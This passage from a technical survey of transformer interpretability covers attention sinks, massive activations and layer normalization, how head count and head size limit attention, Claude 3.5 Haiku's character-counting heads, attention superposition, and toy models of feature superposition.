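Guo and colleagues attribute sinks to how training proceeds. They trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of characters. After most characters, the next one depended only on the current one, but after a "t", an "e" or a space, the network had to repeat the character that came just before that "t", "e" or space. The feed-forward layer learned the ordinary transitions, and the attention head learned the copying. When there was nothing to copy, the head attended to the start marker.

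Both kinds of error were close to zero after about 1,000 training steps, yet attention to the marker kept growing and its value vector kept shrinking. Guo and colleagues call this mutual reinforcement. When the marker's value vector is small, moving attention to it reduces the head's interference with predictions. Once the marker has most of the attention, whatever remains in its value vector interferes more, so training shrinks it further. They saw the same two trends during the training of OLMo-7B, an open language model. In their small models, replacing softmax with ReLU removed the sinks, but replacing the Adam training algorithm with plain gradient descent did not.

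Guo and colleagues' mathematical analysis also allows solutions without a strong sink, in which the marker's value vector exactly offsets what the other tokens contribute. These solutions are compatible with Ran-Milo's theorem because they depend on the assumption that each character occurs equally often in every text. If the mix of characters varies, one fixed vector can't offset every mix, so the random content in Ran-Milo's task rules out this solution. Ran-Milo shows when a single head has to have a sink, and Guo and colleagues show how one develops and why it keeps growing after the network has solved the task.

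Training preferences matter more when the network has alternatives to sinks, such as a pair of opposed heads. Each position could also attend mainly to itself, a diagonal pattern that would avoid bringing in information from elsewhere. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (Súkeník and Lampert, 2026) compares what a network needs to represent sink and diagonal patterns, and uses the difference to explain why pretrained transformers favor sinks.

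Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks protect deep networks from over-mixing. Every attention layer blends information from different positions, and after many layers the vectors at those positions can become too similar to be useful. A head that attends to a sink blends in almost nothing. If this explanation is right, larger models should have more sinks, as they do in the Llama 3.1 family, and so should models trained on longer texts. To test the second prediction, they trained models of about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths, keeping the total number of training tokens the same. Models trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts had many.

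In another experiment, the researchers changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and found that the effect spread much further without the start marker. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing the marker can disrupt a model in other ways. In one of their own small models, trained with a marker always in first place, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

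Preventing over-mixing can't be the whole explanation for sinks, because they also form in one-layer networks, which have no repeated mixing. Language models in general also don't need sinks to predict well. Barbero and colleagues' models had similar losses whether or not they developed sinks, and *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports suppressing sinks without making predictions worse. (It also reports suppressing the massive activations that often accompany sinks while leaving the sinks in place.) Preventing over-mixing may still be one reason deep models keep so many heads dormant. The gating experiments can't settle this, because closing a gate stops a head from both writing anything and mixing positions.

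## Layer normalization and very large activations

The token that serves as an attention sink usually also has massive activations, meaning that a few coordinates of its residual stream are hundreds or thousands of times larger than typical ones. These would dominate everything else at that position if the layers took the residual stream directly as input. In most current models, the layers take a normalized copy instead, so the effect of massive activations depends on what normalization preserves.

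### What normalization discards

Most models use either LayerNorm or the simpler RMSNorm. For a vector *x* with *d* coordinates and mean μ, these are

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu\mathbf{1}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta, \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2 + \epsilon}}$$

Here γ is the gain, β is the offset and ε is the small constant that avoids division by zero. RMSNorm divides by the root mean square of the coordinates.

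Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, describe what LayerNorm does to a vector before the gain and offset apply. It removes the component along (1, 1, …, 1), which is the same as subtracting the mean, and then rescales the rest to length √*d*. RMSNorm only rescales, so its outputs lie on a sphere, as described in *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026). The gain then stretches that sphere unless all the gain's entries have the same magnitude.

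A vector with four coordinates shows the difference, with a gain of 1 and no offset.

| Input | LayerNorm | RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 3, 5, 7) | (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34) | (0.22, 0.65, 1.09, 1.53) |
| (10, 30, 50, 70) | (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34) | (0.22, 0.65, 1.09, 1.53) |
| (11, 13, 15, 17) | (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34) | (0.78, 0.92, 1.06, 1.20) |

Every result has length 2, the square root of the number of coordinates. Multiplying the input by 10 changes neither the LayerNorm result nor the RMSNorm result, and adding 10 to each coordinate changes only the RMSNorm result. The gain and offset can't restore the mean or size that normalization removes, because these vary between tokens while the gain and offset are the same for every token.

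Subtracting the mean changes little in practice. Gupta and colleagues ran a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models and found that the residual stream vector was on average almost perpendicular to (1, 1, …, 1), even in the two models that use RMSNorm. LayerNorm therefore has little to remove in that direction and mainly discards the vector's length.

A layer that reads a normalized stream receives only the vector's direction, so the vector's original size can be inferred only by comparing its coordinates. For instance, if one coordinate always had the value 1 before normalization, its normalized value would show how large the rest of the vector was. Size also affects how much later layers can change the stream's direction. Adding a vector of length 5 can change the direction of a stream vector of length 10 considerably, but it barely changes the direction of one of length 3,000.

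### From one large coordinate to a fixed vector

Sun and colleagues traced massive activations through several Llama and Qwen models. In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward network in the second of 32 layers writes these very large values to the residual stream. They stay there while later layers add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller. A feed-forward network near the end then cancels them by writing values of similar size and opposite sign.

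These feed-forward layers multiply two linear functions of their input, one of which first passes through a smooth gate. For the affected tokens the gate changes almost nothing, so the output is quadratic. In a coordinate *k* that becomes huge, it is approximately

$$\lambda_k\,(u \cdot \tilde{x})^2$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the normalized input, $\lambda_k$ is a large number and *u* is a direction that all the affected coordinates share. An input that lines up with *u* makes them all large together. Doubling the alignment quadruples each of them, so their ratios stay the same.

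The first token lines up with *u* because it can attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same linear map to it in every text, and training can make that map turn almost any token toward *u*. In the seven models Sun and colleagues checked, at least 98 percent of the tokens in the vocabulary developed massive activations when placed first, but they rarely did so elsewhere. Periods and line breaks can develop them too, by attending mostly to themselves in early layers.

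Suppose the residual stream has 4,096 coordinates, two of which are 3,000 and 1,000 while the rest are about 1 in size. RMSNorm turns the two large coordinates into about 60.7 and 20.2 and shrinks the others to about 0.02. If another token has 1,500 and 500 in the same places, its large coordinates also become about 60.7 and 20.2. The two normalized vectors are nearly identical, even if the tokens differ in all of their other 4,094 coordinates.

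Later layers thus receive almost the same sparse vector at that position in every text, so the vector works like a stored parameter. Each head's key matrix maps this vector to a nearly constant key. Sun and colleagues found that such keys typically occupy only one or two dimensions of the head's key space. If the head's queries lie closer to this key than to the keys of ordinary tokens, the position gets most of the attention and becomes a sink. In other heads, the queries lie closer to the ordinary keys, so a massive activation alone doesn't produce a sink.

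### Separating large activations from sinks

Sun and colleagues tested whether sinks need massive activations by training Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, changing one design choice at a time. Their sink ratio is the share of heads in which one position gets more than 30 percent of the attention on average.

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
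|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: normalize each block's input | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Also normalize each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalize outputs, queries and keys only | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Replace normalization with a bounded function of each coordinate | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Head size 8 instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| Head size 8, with 512 heads instead of 32 | 10.7 | 11.0% | 1,205 |
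| Train only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Train only on predictions at positions 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |

Normalizing each block's output limits how much the block can add to the residual stream. With this design, massive activations mostly disappeared but attention sinks remained, so sinks don't require massive activations. Another design uses a bounded function, a version of the hyperbolic tangent, that acts on each coordinate separately, so a large value in one coordinate can't shrink the others. The model with this function had the most sinks of the four normalization designs, so it must produce a stable key for the first token in some other way.

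Shrinking the heads greatly reduced the sink ratio. With 32 heads of size 8, the whole attention layer was also smaller and predictions were worse, which could explain the drop. But the ratio was also low with 512 heads of size 8, which have the same total size as the baseline's heads. Sun and colleagues attribute this to a small head having too little room to keep the sink's key apart from all the others.

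Training only on predictions late in the text produced fewer sinks but larger activations, the opposite of output normalization's effect. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby tokens when predictions have little context. Barbero and colleagues found that longer training texts produce more sinks, which seems to conflict with this conclusion, but they varied the length of the texts rather than which predictions were trained on. When Sun and colleagues kept the early positions and varied only the maximum length, from 256 to 4,096 tokens, the sink ratio stayed between 42 and 46 percent.

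The drop in sinks may also be partly due to how they were measured. Sun and colleagues calculated the ratio on sequences of 64 tokens, but these models' training loss excluded such early positions. The ratio would also miss any sinks that form later in a text.

A trained model can depend on massive activations even if another design would work without them. In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) held the three largest coordinates at zero or at their median value throughout Llama-3-8B. The first token's average share of attention fell from 0.675 to 0.049. The freed attention spread over many tokens, while attention to the current and previous tokens hardly changed.

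In GPT-2 and Pythia-410m, the same intervention left the sink in place. The first token's share went from 0.547 to 0.550 in GPT-2 and from 0.640 to 0.713 in Pythia. Li attributes the difference to the architecture, since Llama uses RMSNorm and encodes position by rotating whole queries and keys, while the other two use LayerNorm. Three models that also differ in size and training data are too few to establish this. The intervention was also drastic, raising the loss in all three models from between 3.2 and 3.8 to between 8.3 and 14.1, whereas fixing random coordinates raised it by at most 0.18. Massive activations therefore matter for something besides sinks, at least in GPT-2 and Pythia.

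### What makes the activations grow

Sun and colleagues regard massive activations as a by-product of normalizing only the inputs of each block, a by-product that the model then learns to use to build sinks. In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) argue nearly the reverse, that sinks cause massive activations during training.

Their argument concerns gradients, which measure how the loss responds to small changes. If $g_d$ is the gradient at a head's output at position *d*, the gradient that reaches the value vector at position *s* is

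$$\sum_{d \ge s} A_{d,s}\, g_d$$

If 2,000 later positions each give the first token half of their attention, its value vector receives gradients whose weights sum to 1,000. In the models Chen and colleagues measured, the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens. RMSNorm multiplies this gradient by at most the largest gain divided by the root mean square of the residual stream as it passes back to the stream. This limit is 100 times lower for a token whose activations are 100 times larger. A large activation therefore limits the gradient that reaches the stream while changing little in the forward pass.

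To test this, Chen and colleagues gave training another way to shrink that gradient. They multiplied each value vector *v* by

$$\frac{\|v\|^2}{\|v\|^2 + C}$$

which is small for a sink's short value vector. In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, the first token's gradient fell from about 40 times the average to 5.6 times. Massive activations shrank considerably, while the sinks remained. The result was similar when the factor affected only the gradients and left the forward computation unchanged. This control is the best evidence that gradients help cause massive activations, because nothing about the forward pass had changed to make them less useful.

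The gradient account also fits some of the evidence Sun and colleagues use for their own account. They infer that massive activations exist mainly to influence queries and keys, based on the model that normalizes only outputs, queries and keys. But the value vectors in that model come from an unnormalized stream, so a large activation wouldn't reduce the gradient that arrives through them either. The models trained only on late predictions, which had huge activations but few sinks, are harder for Chen and colleagues to explain. If those models have sinks beyond the first 64 positions, the conflict may disappear.

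Neither account explains what stops the growth. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, found that weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, does much to stop it. The typical coordinate of the sink token kept growing when they removed weight decay near the peak, but shrank when they kept it. The peak of the largest activation was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the decay rate, so quadrupling the rate roughly halves the peak. Sun and colleagues' model without weight decay is consistent with this, with a largest activation of 12,275, although it had fewer sinks than the baseline.

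McClendon and colleagues also found that chance determines which coordinates are affected. Three Pythia-410m models that differed only in their random seed had no overlap among their three largest coordinates. These coordinates were established by about step 4,000 of 143,000 in training. Apart from its gain, RMSNorm treats all directions alike, so it doesn't explain why the large values line up with single coordinates. McClendon and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this alignment to the Adam training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each weight.

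They removed large coordinates one at a time and found that the gradient depended on the token's total size, not on the largest coordinate in particular. In Pythia-410m at step 16,000, removing one large coordinate lowered attention to the sink by at most 0.015, and removing the top three together lowered it by 0.08. Li fixed the same three coordinates in the finished model and saw attention to the first token rise slightly. The two studies used different methods and different stages of training, but both effects are small compared with the collapse in Llama.

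Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, redesigned the residual stream to test the idea that massive activations arise because one stream has to hold both intermediate work and the final answer. The redesign used a scratch stream that layers could overwrite and an answer stream that they could only add to. In models with 160 million and 290 million parameters, the answer stream still developed an outlier, concentrated on the first token. A stronger penalty on writing to the answer stream concentrated the outlier further.

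Vemula takes this as evidence that massive activations have a function. A simpler explanation is that the answer stream copied the outlier from the scratch stream, since the answer stream's contents come from there and both streams had their outlier in the same coordinate. The scratch stream also fed softmax attention through RMSNorm, so the causes that Sun and Chen propose were still present. The experiment is, however, evidence against the idea that separating the two roles would be enough.

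Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*, studied a design in which each layer reads a softmax-weighted average of earlier layers' outputs instead of their plain sum. This adds a second set of weights that must sum to one, alongside the attention weights. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, kurtosis, a measure of how extreme the outliers are, rose from about 3 to more than 50, and sinks became stronger. Letting both sets of weights sum to less than one, and giving less weight to layers whose heads were mostly inactive, cut kurtosis by 96 percent on average across three models, which suggests that the sum-to-one rule contributes to outliers. But the largest activation before the fix was 28, so these outliers may be a different phenomenon from activations in the thousands.

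*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* identifies another kind of outlier, a coordinate that is large for nearly every token. This coordinate increases the denominator in RMSNorm, which shrinks all the other coordinates. Such outliers persist in gpt-oss, which has neither massive activations nor sinks on real tokens, so removing massive activations doesn't necessarily remove these outliers.

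### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

If layer normalization shapes these mechanisms, removing it should change them. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, removed it from the smallest GPT-2 model. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended this to all four GPT-2 sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters.

They made LayerNorm linear by replacing the standard deviation it calculates for each token with a fixed average. Replacing every LayerNorm at once ruined the model, so they replaced them one by one and trained the model briefly after each change. An extra loss term encouraged similar standard deviations at all positions. The table shows the increase in loss relative to a model that had the same amount of extra training but kept LayerNorm.

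| Model | Training steps | OpenWebText | Filtered Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 300 | +0.067 | +0.065 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 500 | +0.025 | +0.063 |
| GPT-2 Large | 600 | +0.014 | +0.009 |
| GPT-2 XL | 800 | +0.025 | +0.017 |

Further training didn't close the gap. The filtered version of the Pile, a large text collection, leaves out sequences containing tokens that never occur in the training data, OpenWebText. On the unfiltered Pile, the average loss of GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm was 130, compared with about 2.5 for the control, because the model had extremely high loss on a few sequences. GPT-2 can therefore predict ordinary text almost as well without LayerNorm, but is less robust. All of these models were originally trained with LayerNorm, so the results don't show that a large model could learn without it.

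Removing LayerNorm completely disables GPT-2's "confidence neurons". These neurons, in the last feed-forward layer, write large vectors that affect all logits about equally, which by itself barely changes the probabilities. They make predictions less confident by increasing the number the final LayerNorm divides by, which brings the logits closer together. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their averages, the loss rose in the original model but didn't change in the one without LayerNorm. That model was also overconfident, though they suspect the neurons are only part of the reason.

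Removing LayerNorm also made direct logit attribution exact. This method estimates each head's contribution to the logits by treating the final LayerNorm's divisor as fixed. In GPT-2 Small, the estimates were off by 49 percent of the average true effect with LayerNorm, and the error was zero without it. Attribution patching, a faster linear approximation to activation patching, didn't improve, so its errors must come mainly from other nonlinear parts of the network.

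Without LayerNorm, the first token in GPT-2 Medium lost most of its unusual size. The length of its vector stayed between about 300 and 500, compared with a peak of about 3,600 with LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues saw this change even without the extra loss term. The share of heads with a sink fell only from 55.3 to 45.3 percent, which fits Li's finding that GPT-2's sink doesn't depend on its largest coordinates.

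## Number and size of attention heads

Designers choose how many attention heads each layer has and how large they are. A head has only one set of attention weights for each destination position, so computing two different averages of the same tokens at that position requires two heads. A head's size limits which attention weights it can produce. In most designs, head size is the model's width divided by the number of heads, so adding heads makes each one smaller.

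### What a small head can't express

A head's scores for a text of *n* tokens form an *n* × *n* matrix, with a row for each destination and a column for each source. Each entry is the dot product of a query and a key, both vectors of $d_h$ numbers, so the rank of the matrix (its number of linearly independent rows) is at most $d_h$.

Suppose a head of size 1, whose queries and keys are single numbers, reads three tokens without a causal mask, and each token should attend mostly to itself.

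| Token | Query | Weight on token 1 (key −1) | Weight on token 2 (key 0) | Weight on token 3 (key 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.87 |

In an attention head with one-dimensional queries and keys, no query can give token 2 the largest weight if its key lies between the keys of the other two tokens. A positive query gives the most weight to the token with the largest key, and a negative query gives the most weight to the token with the smallest.

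Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020) proved in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* that attention without a mask can produce any set of positive attention weights, given suitable query and key matrices, if the head size is at least the sequence length *n* and the token vectors are linearly independent. The proof sets each score to the logarithm of the desired weight, multiplied by $\sqrt{d_h}$ to offset attention's division by the same factor. Softmax then turns the logarithms back into the weights. Linear independence guarantees that query and key matrices producing these scores exist.

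If a head's size is smaller than the number of tokens, *n*, then for some inputs no query and key matrices can produce certain attention weights. For example, when a head of size 1 reads two tokens represented by 1 and 0, the second token's query is always zero because the token itself is zero. The second token therefore gives both tokens a weight of 0.5 and can't give them weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

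The theorem concerns exact attention weights, which a small head can often approximate. With a head of size 2, any number of tokens can each attend most to themselves if their queries and keys are spaced around a circle, but this requires precision. With 100 tokens on the circle, neighbors are so close together that a token's score with itself must be nearly 1,200 for it to give itself ten times the weight it gives a neighbor.

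Bhojanapalli and colleagues also compared versions of BERT-large, a language model of width 1,024, with the same number of parameters but different numbers of heads. The score on SQuAD, a reading test, fell from 90.9 with 8 heads to 90.6 with 16 and 90.5 with 32. With 8 heads, each head has size 128, which was also the text length in tokens for most of pretraining. This match with the theorem is suggestive, but the drop is small, and the number and size of heads changed together. The researchers recommended making the head size equal to the text length. Current models process thousands of tokens with heads much smaller than the text length, so predicting text well evidently doesn't require the ability to produce every possible attention pattern.

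Head size matters more when a transformer does regression from examples in the prompt. The natural attention score for this task is the dot product of two inputs, which uses every coordinate. If a head is smaller than the input, its score leaves out some directions. *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) found that transformers of various sizes failed at this task unless the head size was nearly as large as the input dimension, and that having several small heads didn't make up for this.

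### Two tasks and too few heads

The heads in He and colleagues' regression networks were large enough for the full dot product, so these networks show the effect of the number of heads alone. In another experiment, each example had six input numbers and two answers. The first answer depended on inputs 1 to 4 and the second on inputs 3 to 6. These dependencies were the same in every prompt, so the network could learn which inputs to use for each answer.

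With one head, the network averaged the examples' answers by similarity, using the same attention weights for both tasks. It gave the shared inputs slightly more influence (ω was about 0.5, compared with 0.42 for the others). With two heads, it learned one positive and one negative head, as in the single-task experiment, and used this pair for both tasks, so each prediction included two irrelevant inputs. With four heads, it learned a separate pair for each task, and each pair ignored the inputs irrelevant to its task.

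With three heads, the pattern varied between runs. In the network that He and colleagues describe, one head was positive for both tasks, another negative for both, and the third positive for one and negative for the other. The simplified example below, in arbitrary units, works the same way. The input columns give the QK circuit's factor ω, and the answer columns give the OV circuit's factor μ.

| Head | Inputs 1–2 | Inputs 3–4 | Inputs 5–6 | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
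|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Positive | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Shared | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

When scores are small, an input's influence on an answer is ω times μ, summed over the heads. For inputs 1 and 2, this gives 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 for the first answer and 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 for the second. Inputs 3 and 4 have an influence of 3 on both answers, while inputs 5 and 6 have an influence of 0 on the first and 3 on the second. The values of μ also sum to zero for each answer, which removes the baseline. Three heads can thus approximate the same two gradient descent steps as four heads can.

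Two heads can't handle both tasks, because their values of μ must be equal and opposite for each answer to cancel the baseline, which makes both predictions depend on the same difference between the heads. Three heads provide two independent differences, one for each task. By this reasoning, *N* tasks could share *N* + 1 heads instead of using 2*N*, but He and colleagues tested only two tasks and expect sharing to become more complicated with more of them.

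With too few heads, the network learned the same algorithm but divided the work differently among them. In the three-head network, every head contributes to both answers, so none can be assigned to a single task. Removing any head would disturb both predictions.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

Heads in a large language model can also share a single task. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model has to count the characters in the current line, infer the width from earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits. Tokens don't come with character counts, so the model must compute these numbers.

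In one experiment, researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged an early layer's residual stream for each character count. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, with 95 percent of their variance in six dimensions. Replacing the activations in those dimensions with the average for a different count changed the model's decision about breaking the line.

If the model represents counts along a curve, their vectors can have similar lengths while the vectors for neighboring counts still point in different directions. Along a straight line, neighboring counts would be very close together unless the vector for 150 were enormous, and layer normalization would discard most of that extra length.

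Five heads in the first layer produce most of the estimate of how many characters have appeared since the last newline. Each head attends to that newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Since tokens average about four characters, a head that attends to the newline for four tokens outputs an estimate of about 16 characters while it does so. Once the newline is out of range, the head outputs a higher estimate. It also adjusts its estimate for whether the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average.

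Each of these heads writes almost along a straight line, but their sum is curved. For example, if one head's output changes mainly between the 4th and 12th tokens of a line of text, and another's changes mainly between the 12th and 20th in a perpendicular direction, their sum moves first in one direction and then in the other. The five heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Using 11 heads from the first two layers raises this to 0.97.

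Later heads, called "boundary heads", compare the character count with the line width. The QK circuit of a boundary head rotates the curve of counts so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head then attends to the earlier newline when the current line is nearly full. One boundary head writes similar outputs when 5 and 17 characters remain, so its output alone doesn't distinguish these cases. Two others respond most strongly at different distances from the end of the line, and the sum of all three outputs distinguishes distances across the whole range.

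Gurnee and colleagues argue that one head can't create the curvature because it only averages and linearly transforms its inputs. This isn't strictly true of every head, since shifting attention among three different value vectors can trace a curve inside their triangle. But in the first layer, an ordinary token's value vector contains no information about its position in the line of text. A head there mostly mixes a newline's vector with a typical token's, and these mixtures lie on a straight line. A larger head would have the same limitation, but several heads can create the curvature by switching between the two vectors at different points.

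This is a good explanation, but the researchers didn't test it by training models with different numbers of heads. They did test the counting heads' role by inserting into ordinary text the characters "@@", which mark positions in records of code changes. Heads that normally attend to the previous newline also attended to "@@", and the model no longer reliably predicted the line break. Across 180 inserted character pairs, those that drew more of these heads' attention away from the newline tended to disrupt the prediction more.

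Later work suggests that the curve's shape holds only over a limited range. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fitted an idealized helix to a language model's representation of counts. The R² was 0.69 for counts from 20 to 150, but fell to 0.18 when the range was extended to 300. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it breaks lines.

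### Attention superposition

In attention superposition, one function is spread over several heads, and one head contributes to several functions. The name comes from the superposition of features in the residual stream.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) described one-layer networks that had to learn rules like "keep … in" → "mind" and "keep … at" → "bay", which a single head can't implement together without mixing up their outputs. When there were more incompatible rules than heads, the networks spread each rule over at least two heads. But Anthropic later acknowledged that two heads with opposite signs can solve the task exactly, so these networks had enough heads after all.

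In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a small model fit five functions into two heads, as long as each function moved only a few kinds of information. The model was given the five attention patterns and only had to mix them, so the limit on score matrices didn't apply.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for attention superposition in a real 18-layer language model by approximating attention layers with 100,000 learned features, each of which could combine the attention patterns of several heads. When they restricted every feature to one head, the approximation usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same error, and the features were harder to interpret. Some of the difference may arise only because features that can combine heads are more flexible. Jermyn and colleagues describe the results as preliminary and as a "moderate update"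 toward superposition.

They also tried replacing a layer with a much wider one made of many simple heads, but had trouble training it. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, made a similar approach work with a method called Lorsa. For each 12-head layer of the language model Pythia-160M, they trained about 6,000 small heads to reproduce the layer's output. Each small head writes in a single direction, and only 64 are active at each token.

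About a quarter of these small heads corresponded to functions spread over several original heads. One, for example, predicts a repeated "you" and draws almost equally on two induction heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, three small heads together identify the first number in "36 + 62 =". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to final digits from 4 to 6, and the third to final digits from 6 to 8, so only 36 fits all three.

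Lorsa is better at separating what heads copy than where they attend. In Pythia, groups of 64 small heads share one QK circuit, because giving them smaller separate circuits made the approximation much worse. Most of the small heads are never active, and Lorsa can't find functions spread over several layers. Jermyn and colleagues found signs of such functions when they analyzed two layers together, which took about half as many active features as analyzing each layer separately.

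Splitting a head's attention scores into simpler terms may help explain where the head attends. The score matrix has rank at most $d_h$, so it is a sum of at most $d_h$ rank-one terms. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) examined such terms in Pythia heads known to take part in one task. During training, fewer terms generally came to account for the heads' attention.

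Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weights of whole layers without treating heads as separate units. Their method divides each weight matrix into simple pieces that add up to the original. It looks for pieces where only a few matter for any one input. The output should stay about the same when the others are removed, even if an adversary chooses which ones.

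In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, a single pair of pieces, one in the query matrix and one in the key matrix, produced attention to recent tokens in several heads of one layer. Removing the query piece sharply reduced this attention in all of them. Together with a different key piece, the same query piece also directed attention to punctuation and line breaks in most of the layer's heads. One head gave about 60 percent of its attention to the previous token. A researcher studying heads one by one would probably call it the previous-token head, even though other heads used the same pieces to attend to recent tokens.

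Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that several heads let the model copy more information from the previous token than one head could carry. If so, head size would be one cause of the superposition. The heads' OV circuits seemed to read from somewhat different parts of the residual stream, but they overlapped about as much as random matrices would, so the evidence for this explanation is weak.

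## Residual stream width, superposition and factored representations

The width of the residual stream limits how much a network can represent at each position. Through superposition, a network can represent more features than the stream has dimensions, but this causes some interference between features. It can also learn a representation of the data that needs fewer dimensions.

### Features, neurons and directions

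A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". Researchers usually assume that each feature has a direction in the residual stream, and that the feature's value determines how far the stream extends in that direction. The stream is then roughly a weighted sum,

$$h = \sum_i f_i\, w_i$$

where $f_i$ is the value of feature *i* and $w_i$ is its direction. Many features fit this description, but not all do. The character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, lie along a curve.

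A space of *m* dimensions has at most *m* mutually perpendicular directions. In superposition, a network represents more than *m* features, so some of their directions overlap, but it must still be able to tell the features apart. Under the definition in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a single decoder must recover the value of every feature to within a set tolerance.

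A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features, and a code is distributed if many neurons together represent one feature. Both properties depend on how the feature directions line up with the neurons, and both can occur without superposition. Suppose two features lie along the axes of a two-neuron layer, so that each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features and spreads each feature over both neurons. The directions are still at right angles, so there is no superposition, and rotating them back restores the original code.

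Polysemantic neurons can also arise when a layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Shi and colleagues cite experiments by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which random initial weights put several features on the same neuron and training did not separate them. Polysemantic neurons are therefore weak evidence that a network has too few neurons for its features.

### The toy model of 2022

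The standard account of superposition comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained small networks to compress a list of feature values into fewer numbers and then restore it. The restored values are

$$\hat f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top} W f + b)$$

The columns of the matrix *W* are the feature directions, *b* is a learned offset, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Before ReLU, the value for feature *i* is

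$$\|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i$$

The first term comes from the feature itself, and the sum is interference from features whose directions overlap with it. ReLU removes negative interference. A negative offset also removes small positive interference, but it shrinks the feature's own value.

Even a single dimension can hold two features if both are rare. If each feature is 0 or 1 and their directions are +1 and −1, the network stores the first value minus the second.

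| Active features | Stored number | Restored values |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| First only | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Second only | −1 | 0 and 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 and 0 |

The network makes a mistake only when both features are active. If each is active 5 percent of the time, independently of the other, both are active in 0.25 percent of inputs, and the expected squared error is 0.005. Storing one feature and always guessing zero for the other gives an expected error of 0.05, ten times as much. Sharing is worthwhile only because the features are sparse, meaning rarely active. If each were active half the time, the two errors would be equal.

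This arrangement also depends on ReLU. Shi and colleagues calculate that no linear readout can explain more than half of the variance in either feature, however rare the features are. In this example, the ReLU readout explains about 95 percent of the variance. A poor score from a linear probe therefore doesn't show that a feature is absent. In a transformer, an attention head's value vectors are linear functions of the normalized residual stream, so the head copies interference along with the feature. A feed-forward layer can filter out some of that interference.

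In larger toy models, Elhage and colleagues found that some features had their own dimensions after training, others shared dimensions, and the rest were not represented, depending on each feature's sparsity and importance. The directions of features that shared dimensions often formed regular shapes, such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons. The researchers regarded their catalog of shapes as tentative, and Shi and colleagues report that a different training objective produces different arrangements.

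### How much directions must overlap

The Welch bound gives a minimum for the worst overlap. For *d* vectors of length 1 in *m* dimensions, with *d* greater than *m*, at least one pair satisfies

$$|w_i \cdot w_j| \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)}}$$

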